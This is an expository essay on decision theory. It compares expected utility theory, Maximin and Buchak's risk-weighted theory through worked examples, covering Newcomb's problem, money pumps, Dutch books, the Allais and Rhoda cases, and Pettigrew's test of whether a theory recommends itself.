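# Judging decision theories by a single decision problem or by a sequence of choices

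## Decision problems, decision theories and the ways of testing them

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person chooses when unsure how the world is. A decision theory takes the person's aims as given and evaluates the available means of achieving them; whether the aims are good is a question for ethics. The orthodox view, expected utility theory, has several rivals, and much of the argument between them relies on examples. Someone describes a choice, works out which option a theory recommends, and shows that a person who follows the recommendation does badly. Whether doing badly in one problem is a reason to reject a theory depends a good deal on what "badly" means, and defining that exactly takes some vocabulary.

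### States, options and utilities

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, works with a small medical example. A doctor is sure that a patient has one of two illnesses but cannot tell which. Medicine 1 almost completely cures Illness 1 and does nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 makes a patient with Illness 1 worse, and completely cures Illness 2. On a scale that puts the patient's present condition at 3, the possible results are these:

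| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

Each column is a state of the world, a way things might be, and exactly one state is actual. Each row is an option. Each number is a utility, which measures how much the patient values having taken that option if the world is in that state. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and credences in all the states add up to 1. After hearing the doctor, this patient is 40% confident of Illness 1 and 60% confident of Illness 2. From here on, a "decision problem" means a set of options with a utility for each option in every state.

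Utilities carry more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to explain how they are usually measured. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. As with temperature, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative distances stay the same. Utility can also differ from money. In an example Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper may not, because the same amount of money matters more to the pauper.

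The holiday method assumes that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Defenders of some rivals to expected utility theory reject this assumption, so they need another way to set the scale. Some of them have one, described below.

A decision theory can now be defined as a function from a decision problem, together with whichever of the person's attitudes the theory uses, such as credences or a taste for risk, to a set of permissible options. The set may contain more than one option, most simply when two of them tie. Writers differ over what it means for an option to be in the set. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) point out in *Choosing How to Choose* that some writers take the theory to endorse each option in the set, while others take it only to have not ruled them out. This difference hardly matters for ties, but it matters more for theories that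 permit many options.

One option dominates another if it is better in every state. Neither medicine dominates the other, since each is better against one illness. Medicine 1 would dominate a third medicine worth 8 against Illness 1 and 2 against Illness 2. On this strict definition, Medicine 1 does not dominate doing nothing, which is worth 3 either way, because it is better if the patient has Illness 1 but only equal if the patient has Illness 2.

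### Three rules for choosing

Expected utility theory permits an option if no other option has a higher average utility, where each state's weight in the average is the person's credence in it. Write o(s) for the utility of option o in state s, and P(s) for the credence in s. With n states,

EU(o) = P(s₁) × o(s₁) + P(s₂) × o(s₂) + … + P(sₙ) × o(sₙ).

The expected value of Medicine 1 is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, and that of Medicine 2 is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the patient should take Medicine 2.

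Maximin, a rule that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for Medicine 2, so under this rule the patient should take Medicine 1. The rule doesn't use credences, so the recommendation would be the same for a patient who was 99% sure of having Illness 2. That looks absurd for such a patient, but less so for one with no idea how likely either illness is.

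Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in a 2013 book, lies between these. It generalizes an earlier proposal by the economist John Quiggin. The easiest way to understand it is to start by rearranging the ordinary sum for expected utility, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, does. An option's possible utilities, from lowest to highest, are u₁ to uₙ. The person is certain of getting at least u₁, and has some probability of also gaining the step from u₁ to u₂, a smaller or equal probability of also gaining the next step, and so on. Expected utility equals u₁ plus the sum of these steps, each multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far. For Medicine 1 the sum is 3 + 0.4 × (9 − 3) = 5.4, as before.

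Buchak's theory keeps this sum and changes the weights. A risk function r turns each probability into a new number between 0 and 1:

REU(o) = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Each gain is measured from the utility just below it, not from the lowest one (the third term in Pettigrew's 2023 draft has a misprint here). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), requires that r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1 and r never falls as the probability rises. Pettigrew also assumes that r is continuous and always rising. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is convex, curving upwards like p², gains that come only in the better states are weighted by less than their probability, and the person is risk-averse. If r is concave, the person is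 risk-seeking.

Pettigrew's illustration is a choice between 1 unit of utility for sure and a fair coin toss that pays 3 or 0. The toss has an expected utility of 1.5, so an expected utility maximizer takes it. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is only 0 + (0.5)² × 3 = 0.75, so the person should take the sure unit, which is still worth 1. The same risk function also reverses the ranking of the medicines. Medicine 1 is now worth 3 + 0.16 × 6 = 3.96 and Medicine 2 is worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6. Unlike Maximin, this rule takes credences into account. If the patient's confidence in Illness 2 rises to 0.8, Medicine 2 is worth 6.4 and Medicine 1 is worth 3.24, so the patient should take Medicine 2.

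The encyclopedia's article on rivals to expected utility theory uses two coffee drinkers to argue against putting all caution into the utilities and leaving the averaging alone. Both drinkers prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One loves a first cup but cannot tolerate a second. The other enjoys every cup equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first. Buchak's theory represents the first drinker's reason in the utilities and the other's in the risk function. It also has its own theorem for recovering utilities, credences and the risk function from a person's preferences, so it does not depend on the holiday method.

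### When the choice bears on the state

All three rules, as stated, treat the state of the world as fixed, whichever option the person chooses. This causes no problem in the medicine example, because taking a pill neither changes which illness the patient already has nor gives any evidence about it. A decision problem has act-state independence when the person's choice neither affects the state of the world nor is evidence about it. In symbols, P(s | o) = P(s) for every state s and option o, where P(s | o) is the probability of s given that the person takes o.

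Without that assumption, reasoning from dominance can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues against studying for an exam because the effort is wasted whether the student is going to pass or fail. Suppose a pass is worth 10, a fail is worth 0, and studying subtracts 2. Not studying then yields 10 rather than 8 if the student passes, and 0 rather than −2 if the student fails, so it dominates. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, its expected value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, while the expected value of not studying is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

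Leonard Savage, whose 1954 version of expected utility theory assumes that states are independent of the options, would have the student redraw the table with the states "would pass either way", "would pass only by studying" and "would fail either way". Studying does not change which of these holds, and it is clearly better in the second, so not studying no longer dominates. The entry on decision theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats smoking in the same way: the states should describe how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco rather than how long the smoker will live. The drawback, the entry notes, is that whoever draws up the table must already know which states the person regards as independent of the options.

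### Newcomb's problem

In one famous case, redrawing the table does not settle which option to choose. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A being whose predictions are almost always right offers someone two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The being has already predicted the choice, and it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The person knows all this.

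| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The person's choice cannot affect whether the money is already in place, but it is strong evidence about which state is actual. Act-state independence therefore holds causally but fails evidentially.

Evidential decision theory judges options by how good the outcome can be expected to be, given that the person chooses them. Richard Jeffrey gave it its standard form in 1965: take the ordinary sum and replace P(s) with P(s | o). Suppose that the being is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice the person makes, and let a dollar stand for a unit of utility. The sums are

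- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends one-boxing, and with these prizes it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory judges options by what they can be expected to cause. Robert Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972 (Stalnaker 1980), is an early statement of the idea. It proposes weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen" instead of the probability of the outcome given the act. An act can be a sign of a good state without helping to bring it about, and, in Stalnaker's words, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is already in the past, so the probability x of finding the million is the same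 whether the person were to take one box or both. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000x. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000x + $1,000(1 − x), or $1,000,000x + $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends two-boxing, which is worth $1,000 more whatever x is.

Later writers, including David Lewis, built causal decision theory on different foundations, but their versions agree about Newcomb's problem. Causal and evidential decision theory seldom disagree outside cases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" gives conditions under which the two theories' ways of calculating expected utility must agree. The main condition is that the options are probabilistically independent of the states. The medicine table satisfies this condition, so causal and evidential theorists would both prescribe Medicine 2.

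### Testing by cases, by principles and by results

Pettigrew's draft distinguishes three ways people have tried to settle disagreements about decision theories. The first is to compare a theory's verdict in a particular case with what seems right. The second is to check whether the theory satisfies some general principle that seems right. The third is to look at how well those who follow the theory do.

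Newcomb's problem is a test by cases, and the results have not been encouraging. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". When Martin Gardner wrote about it in *Scientific American* in 1973, the readers who wrote to him favoured one-boxing by five to two. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Letter-writers are hardly a fair sample, and a majority would prove little anyway. Each side regards the other's verdict as the mistake, and the case contains nothing else that could settle the disagreement.

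A test by principles can run into the same trouble. The principle most often used to support expected utility theory is Independence. According to Independence, if two gambles have the same chance of the same prize, that shared part should not affect which gamble a person prefers. Many people violate this principle in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, even though it sounds almost undeniable in the abstract, and on reflection they often see nothing wrong with their preferences. Expected utility theory forbids the Allais preferences, and Buchak's theory can permit them. A review of Buchak's book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, lists the possible responses, each of which has defenders: give up expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational after all, or redescribe the prizes until the conflict disappears. Pettigrew observes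 that one person may find the Allais preferences more compelling and another may find Independence more compelling, while someone drawn to both may be unable to tell which attracts them more.

*How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more radically to judging theories by cases. It argues that to judge that one should choose A is to claim that there are decisive reasons for A, so any justification has to come from those reasons and the judgement adds none of its own. If so, a verdict would be weak support for a theory even if everybody shared it. But a widely shared verdict can still be a sign of a reason nobody has yet put into words, even if the essay is right that justification comes only from reasons. Verdicts and principles do eliminate some theories, but they cannot settle the cases on which serious rivals differ, because defenders of each theory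 have usually chosen their positions with those cases in mind.

Results seem to offer a firmer test, since the parties can perhaps agree that a decision theory is there to help people get what they want. But as Pettigrew and colleagues point out, to assess a theory as a means to one's ends, one already needs an account of which means are rational. Suppose one patient takes Medicine 1 and another, in the same position, takes Medicine 2. If both have Illness 1, the first does better, by 9 to 0. If both have Illness 2, the second does better, by 10 to 3. To say which policy serves patients better before anyone knows the illness, one has to weigh these outcomes against each other, and expected utility theory, Maximin and Buchak's theory are rival ways of doing so.

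A decision theory also shouldn't be judged by whether its followers always end up richest. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that for any theory one can describe a problem that pays people simply for following a different one. Partly for this reason, it is not decisive that two-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money than one-boxers. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose the narrower standard of voluntary loss, where a person accepts a certain or expected loss although an option with no loss was available. Causal and evidential theorists calculate expectations differently, so they can still disagree about expected losses, but this problem doesn't arise for certain losses. Another way to avoid the difficulty is to evaluate a theory's advice by the theory's own standard.

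Expected utility theory, Maximin and Buchak's theory all rule out a course of action that leaves a person worse off than another would in every state, as long as the choice does not affect which state occurs. The classic tests of a theory by its results are meant to show that following the theory can lead a person to take such a course of action, and they usually need more than one choice to show it. In the "money pump", for example, a person pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the starting item and less money.

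## The case against theories that lose over a sequence of choices

Pettigrew calls tests of this kind exploitability arguments. The best known is the money pump, which is usually directed against a set of preferences.

### The money pump

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955, in which an academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean can also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title in each pair means only slightly less salary. But the academic prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up for a title. So the dean charges the academic $20 to replace A with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A. The academic ends up with contract A again, has lost $60, and would accept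 the same trades again.

Refusing to pay for any swap would not help the academic. If the academic prefers C to A, they prefer it by some margin, so there should be some sum, perhaps tiny, that they would pay to swap A for C.

Gustafsson accepts that it need not be irrational to lose money to someone who knows more than you, so the argument has to work against a person who knows from the start which offers will come. The dean's scheme does not, because an academic with this foresight can reason backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, the academic would pay to replace B with A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A with $60 gone, while refusing it leaves C with $20 gone, which the academic prefers. So the academic would stop after one swap, having paid $20 for a contract that looked better than A, and would not face a certain loss.

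The dean can avoid this problem by changing the offers. Suppose the dean first offers to close the file if the academic pays $20 to keep A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers a free swap of A for B, and if the academic refuses again, a free swap of A for C. Reasoning backwards, the academic would take C at the last offer. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus $20. If the academic prefers A to B by more than $20, the academic pays $20 to keep A, even though refusing all three offers would have kept it for nothing.

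Backward reasoning assumes that people would act rationally, and trust themselves to do so, even at points they could reach only by having already acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The dean's second scheme needs a weaker assumption, because the recommended choice ends the sequence at once. Suppose the academic could rationally refuse the first two offers. A rational academic could then reach the third offer, and would take C there. But refusing B at the second offer would then have meant choosing C over B, which the academic's own preferences forbid. So at most the first refusal could be rational. If it were, a rational academic could reach the second offer and would take B. The first refusal would then have meant choosing B over A minus $20, which the same preferences also forbid. So, given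 these preferences, the only rational move is to accept the first offer and pay the $20.

Someone might object that "A minus $20, when I could have had A for nothing" is a different and worse outcome than plain "A minus $20", so the academic should refuse after all. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that if people could redescribe outcomes without limit, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is not rational to care about this one.

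That is a strong case against cyclic preferences, but it doesn't help us choose between expected utility theory, Maximin and Buchak's theory. Each assigns every option a number and ranks options by those numbers, so none can produce a cycle. A sequence that makes Maximin or Buchak's theory lose has to involve risk.

### Two bets on a tennis match

The simplest such sequence comes from a lecture that the philosopher gave in Oxford, Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*. Paolini is about to play a tennis match. One bookmaker offers, for £1, a bet that pays £3 if she wins. Another then offers, for £1, a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Taking a pound as a unit of utility, the results are:

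| | Paolini wins | Paolini loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first bet | 2 | −1 |
| Accept the second bet | −1 | 2 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |
| Decline both | 0 | 0 |

An expected utility maximizer never declines both bets. If p is its credence that Paolini wins, the first bet has an expected value of 3p − 1 and the second 2 − 3p. It declines the first only if p is at most 1/3, and the second only if p is at least 2/3.

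Maximin requires a person to decline each bet, since the worst result of betting is −1 and the worst result of declining is 0. Some followers of Buchak's theory also decline. For someone who thinks the match is even, each bet is worth −1 + 3r(1/2), which is negative whenever r(1/2) is below 1/3. With r(p) = p² it is −0.25. These people end up with 0, although taking both bets would have given them 1 whoever won. If the bookmakers had instead offered a single choice between 0 and 1, both theories would have required them to take the 1.

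The example depends on treating pounds as units of utility, and Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that there may be no commodity for which this is legitimate. Someone might mind losing £1 more than they would enjoy winning £2. At even odds, expected utility theory advises this person against each bet considered alone, so if they followed the theory one bet at a time, they too would miss the certain pound. Without a suitable commodity, the tennis bets therefore don't distinguish expected utility theory from its rivals.

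The money pump is less exposed to Schick's objection. It needs the final contract to be worse than the original in some respect, but it does not need the value of money to add up evenly. The objection also concerns Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that are certain to lose money to show that credences should obey the laws of probability. Brad Armendt's article *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* defends the Dutch book argument as more valuable than most of its critics think. For stakes of a pound or two, the assumption that the value of money adds up evenly is probably close enough to the truth for many people.

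Teddy Seidenfeld's defence, from 2004, is that merely permitting a sure loss is a less serious fault in a theory than requiring one. This helps some theories for people without exact credences, such as E-Admissibility, which permits any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the person's credal set (the set of functions that represents their beliefs). Suppose Paolini's chance of winning ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across that set. Declining the first bet is best at 0.2 and declining the second is best at 0.8, so the person may decline both. But accepting each bet is best at other values, so the person may also accept both and collect the pound. The defence doesn't help Maximin, or Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², because these theories require the person to decline. Even for E-Admissibility, the defence is weaker than it looks, because the theory gives the person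 no reason to prefer accepting both bets to declining both.

### Seeing the second bet coming

Foresight helps with the tennis bets too. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) takes up the issue in answer to the philosopher James M. Joyce, whose example concerns a man named Jacob with the risk function p². One bookmaker will sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker will then buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers the offers separately, he would pay at most 9 cents for the bet, since 0.3² = 0.09. To sell it with no such bet in hand, he would want at least 51 cents, since he would keep his dollar with a probability of only 0.7, and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. He therefore refuses both offers and forgoes a certain 40 cents.

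Buchak answers that her theory does not tell Jacob to consider the two offers separately, because what a bet is worth to him depends on what else he holds and expects to hold. If he knows that both offers are coming, he compares whole plans, finds that buying and then selling is best, and starts by buying.

The same reasoning applies to a follower of Maximin in the tennis case. Someone who already has the first bet will get either 2 or −1. Maximin then recommends taking the second bet, because the two together guarantee 1. A person who foresees this can safely accept the first bet.

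If the second offer comes as a surprise, Jacob does miss the money. Buchak argues that this shows no irrationality, because Jacob never sees a way to get free money and turns it down. Gustafsson, who opposes Buchak in the wider dispute, sets the same condition for a good money pump. The tennis bets therefore count against a person who treats every choice as the only one, and such a person would also do badly following expected utility theory.

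### A loss that foresight does not prevent

A better case against Buchak's theory uses the Allais preferences. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. *Money-Pump Arguments* builds a money pump from preferences with this structure. In a version with Allais's prizes, a fair coin decides which lottery the person will hold, and after the toss someone offers to exchange it for another.

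| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery in hand | 11% chance of $1 million | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million |
| Exchange on offer | 10% chance of $5 million | $1 million for certain |

Whichever way the coin lands, the person prefers the exchange enough to pay a small fee for it. But before the toss, the overall chances are 50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing, with or without the exchange, so a plan to exchange either way only adds the fee. A person who foresees this would pay a smaller fee before the toss to prevent any exchange, even though they could avoid it for free by refusing the exchange after the toss.

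The person's caution can't justify paying, because the chances of winning each prize stay the same throughout and only the fees differ. Gustafsson uses the same construction against the Ellsberg pair, a common pattern of preferences about unknown probabilities, and Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a two-step sequence in which causal decision theorists are certain to lose money. Since foresight doesn't prevent these losses, a defender of these theories has to say something about the person who makes the choices.

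### One person or a series of selves

David Christensen argued in the 1990s that a guaranteed loss spread over different times need not show irrationality. If one friend declines a bet on Paolini winning and another declines a bet on her losing, together they miss a guaranteed pound, but neither has been foolish. On the time-slice view, a person's earlier and later selves are in much the same position as the two friends, and each is responsible only for its own choice.

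This is most plausible when the selves want different things. Suppose someone takes A over B today, then pays tomorrow to swap A for B because the passage of time has reversed their preference. Robert Strotz studied such reversals in 1955, and certain ways of discounting the future lead to them. The two selves can naturally be described as disagreeing. In the Allais pump, though, the person's tastes never change, and all the choices could take place within a minute. Any conflict between selves arises because the person's way of evaluating risks ranks the options differently before and after the coin toss.

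Resolute choice is nearly the opposite defence. Around 1990, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen argued that a person can use a decision theory to choose a whole plan and then carry it out, even if a later step looks unattractive when it comes. A resolute person in the Allais pump would plan to refuse the exchange, still refuse it after seeing the coin land, and so pay no fees.

The drawback of this defence is that it makes the past matter in an unusual way. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach. Once the coin has landed heads, the person who keeps the 11% chance of $1 million is passing up a lottery they prefer because of what would have happened on tails. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational. A resolute chooser can answer that the policy leaves them better off in every state than someone who pays to avoid temptation. Examples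 probably can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether to evaluate the choice or the plan.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs pressed the point against Buchak with a further case, and Buchak replied in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015). Briggs's character Rhoda follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² and faces the first Allais choice. Buchak's book illustrates Allais's prizes with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, which make this case easy to work through. With the safe option, all 100 tickets in a lottery pay $1 million. With the gamble, 89 tickets pay $1 million, 10 pay $5 million and one pays nothing. The safe option is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so Rhoda prefers the safe option.

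Before Rhoda chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the 11 on which the options differ, and to add a small bonus, say 0.005 units of utility, if she listens. If she learns that the ticket is among the 11, the safe option is still worth 1, but the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will gamble. If she learns that it is one of the other 89, her choice makes no difference. Listening therefore amounts to getting the gamble plus the bonus, which she currently values at 0.9951. This is less than 1, so she refuses the information and the bonus and takes the safe option. Yet she could have listened, collected the bonus and still taken the safe option, and she would have been better off whichever ticket won.

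Briggs concludes that Rhoda has chosen a dominated strategy. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy that another available strategy dominates, but denies that the better strategy was available. Rhoda refused the information because of what she predicted she would do later, and this reasoning treats her future choice as a fact about the world, like someone else's choice. On this view, her options are what she can decide now, and "listen, then play safe" is never among them. Briggs replies that a strategy can be available to Rhoda even if there is no single time at which it is available, because she can take each step when she comes to it.

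Buchak's main argument against this divides Rhoda into two people, an uninformed Rhoda who decides whether to listen and an informed one who then picks a lottery. Both would prefer that the first listen and the second play safe, but the second would gamble if she had the chance, so the first doesn't listen. Most theorists would call this result unfortunate without calling either person irrational. A minority would call it irrational, but they usually believe that the two people could commit themselves to a joint plan, and in that case Rhoda could commit herself too. So the result counts against Buchak's theory only for someone who believes both that people should treat their later choices as something to predict and that certain losses over time are irrational. Buchak thinks these beliefs fit together badly, and suggests that resolute choice may be the better position if the parts of one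 life have a unity that separate people lack.

This reply defends each of Rhoda's choices better than it defends her preferences. When a critic objected that the free contract in the money pump was not really available, Gustafsson answered that the preferences themselves had made it unavailable, and that the argument was about those preferences. The same answer applies to Rhoda. An expected utility maximizer who expected the same information would not have to guard against their later self, because whatever they learned, the option that was then best for them would also be part of the plan that looked best beforehand. Buchak denies that needing to guard against oneself shows irrationality, but it is still a disadvantage, and in this case it leaves Rhoda 0.005 worse off.

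### One failure against the rest of the record

One objection to exploitability arguments does not depend on any view about selves or plans. In the 2023 draft, Pettigrew observes that such an argument covers one sequence of decisions, or at most others built like it, and does not show how the theory does elsewhere. People do not usually throw away a tool because it works badly in one situation, since it may work well enough in others to make up for it.

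An earlier post by Pettigrew, *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), comes close to this point while arguing about credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which is true. The credences add up to slightly less than 1, so a bookmaker can arrange a set of bets that together guarantee this person a loss. But suppose each credence leads to the corresponding bet only 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 bets go through is then 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Pettigrew asks what is so irrational about credences that so seldom lead to a guaranteed loss.

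Much of the rest of the post concerns how having a belief or preference relates to acting on it. Someone who believes a car is two years old has some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and someone who believes it has done 200,000 miles has some reason to sell it for £500. Someone who acted on each belief in turn would lose £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with holding both. This part matters less when the target is a decision theory, because a decision theory is itself an account of how to act on beliefs and preferences. The point about rarity still applies.

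Rare losses are excusable only if the theory gains something elsewhere, as it does in a small example from the 2025 lecture. A person will face one of two sequences, each with probability one half. Sequence A is the pair of tennis bets above. Sequence B is the first of those bets twice, so both bets are on Paolini winning. The person thinks the match is even and follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p³, which is very risk-averse. Any single bet is worth −1 + 3 × (1/2)³ = −0.625, so the person declines every bet in either sequence.

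We can judge that policy by comparing the plans available to the person. The opening bet is the same in both sequences, so a person who doesn't yet know which one has begun must make the same choice in A and B. That leaves eight possible plans. Each sequence has two possible results, which makes four equally likely cases. The last column below gives each plan's value by the person's own standard.

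| Plan | A, wins | A, loses | B, wins | B, loses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the first bet and the second bet of A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.141 |
| Accept only the second bet of A | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.547 |
| Accept only the second bet of B | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.547 |
| Accept only the first bet | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.625 |
| Accept only the second bet, in either sequence | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.625 |
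| Accept every bet | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −0.688 |
| Accept the first bet and the second bet of B | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | −1.172 |

Declining every bet is worth 0, more than any of the seven alternatives. The next best is the plan in the second row. Its worst result is −1, it has a 3/4 chance of at least 1, and it has a 1/4 chance of 2, so its value is −1 + 2 × (3/4)³ + 1 × (1/4)³ = −9/64, or about −0.14. Accepting every bet is worth −2 + 3 × (3/4)³ + 3 × (1/4)³ = −11/16, or about −0.69. Declining every bet still forgoes a certain pound in Sequence A, but every plan that secures that pound also risks a loss in Sequence B, and this person cares more about avoiding that loss.

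This doesn't depend on shortsightedness. Someone who accepted the opening bet would then accept the second bet in Sequence A and decline it in Sequence B, which is the plan worth −0.14. A person who foresees this declines the opening bet.

The result is fragile, however. If the person could tell the sequences apart from the start, the best plan would be to accept both bets in A and neither in B, which is worth (1/2)³ × 1 = 0.125. If the probability of Sequence A rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the plan in the second row would be worth about 0.03, which is better than declining everything. For a less cautious person with r(p) = p², that plan beats declining everything even at the original probabilities. Each bet alone is still worth −0.25, but the plan is worth −1 + 2 × (3/4)² + 1 × (1/4)² = 0.1875, so by this person's own standard, declining every bet on its own merits is a worse policy than accepting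 some of them.

So a guaranteed loss in one sequence can be acceptable, depending on which decisions the person expects to face and how they weigh good results against bad ones. Expected utility theory would give a different verdict even on the lecture's example, since accepting every bet has an average value of 1 and declining every bet has an average value of 0. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore judge each theory by its own standard, asking whether it would recommend itself.

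## The case for asking a theory whether it recommends itself

Judging how well a decision theory does overall requires weighing its good results in some problems against its bad results in others, and rival theories disagree about how to do that. *Self-recommending decision theories* (Pettigrew 2022), the blog post that introduced the test, considers comparing theories by how well each does on average over all the problems a person might face. Expected utility theory does best by this measure, but an average that counts every problem equally is just an expected utility with equal probabilities, so the comparison relies on the theory it is supposed to test. Pettigrew instead judges each theory by its own standard, applying it to the choice of which theory to follow and checking whether it permits following itself.

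The 2023 draft develops this into a replacement for exploitability arguments. Those arguments rely on a sequence of choices, so a theory's defender can reply that each choice belongs to a different self. Pettigrew answers that some theories fail to recommend themselves "even when there is only a single decision problem in play". The person will make only one ordinary choice, so the defender can't give that reply. Schick's objection about money doesn't apply either, because nobody has to add the results of one bet to those of another.

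The person will face only a single problem but does not yet know which one. If they did know, choosing a theory would amount to choosing an option in that problem, and any theory would recommend itself because it would already recommend the option it picks. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore accept that no theory will fail the test for every possible set of expectations about which problem the person will face.

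### Setting up the second-order decision

Pettigrew and colleagues compare the choice to leaving instructions for a stockbroker before knowing which investments will be on offer. The instructions have to cover every case that might arise, and the client can judge them in advance by what they would lead the broker to do.

In a small version of the tennis example, someone is 40% confident that Paolini will win her match. A bookmaker is about to offer them a bet that pays £10 if she wins. The price will be either £2 or £5, and they think each is equally likely. Each pound is again worth one unit of utility. The first-order states are that Paolini wins and that she loses. The possible first-order decision problems are whether to buy at £2 and whether to buy at £5.

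A second-order state combines a first-order state with a decision problem, for example "Paolini wins and the price is £5". There are four such states here. If the price gives no information about the match, each state's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, so the example has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The options at this level are picking strategies, each of which assigns one option to every problem that might arise. A picking strategy's utility in a second-order state is the utility of the option it picks there. For example, the strategy of buying at either price has a utility of 10 − 5 = 5 when Paolini wins and the price is £5. The last column of the table gives each strategy's expected utility.

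| Picking strategy | £2, wins (0.2) | £2, loses (0.3) | £5, wins (0.2) | £5, loses (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at either price | 8 | −2 | 5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Buy only at £2 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buy only at £5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expected utility maximizer who is 40% confident of a win values the bet at £4, so they buy it if it is offered at £2 and decline it at £5. This strategy also has the highest expected utility in the table, so in this case expected utility theory recommends its own way of choosing.

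The calculation leaves out the effort of applying a theory and the risk of applying it wrongly. In real life, a good theory might be a poor guide because nobody could work out what it recommends. The test excludes this possibility, so being hard to use is no excuse for a theory that fails.

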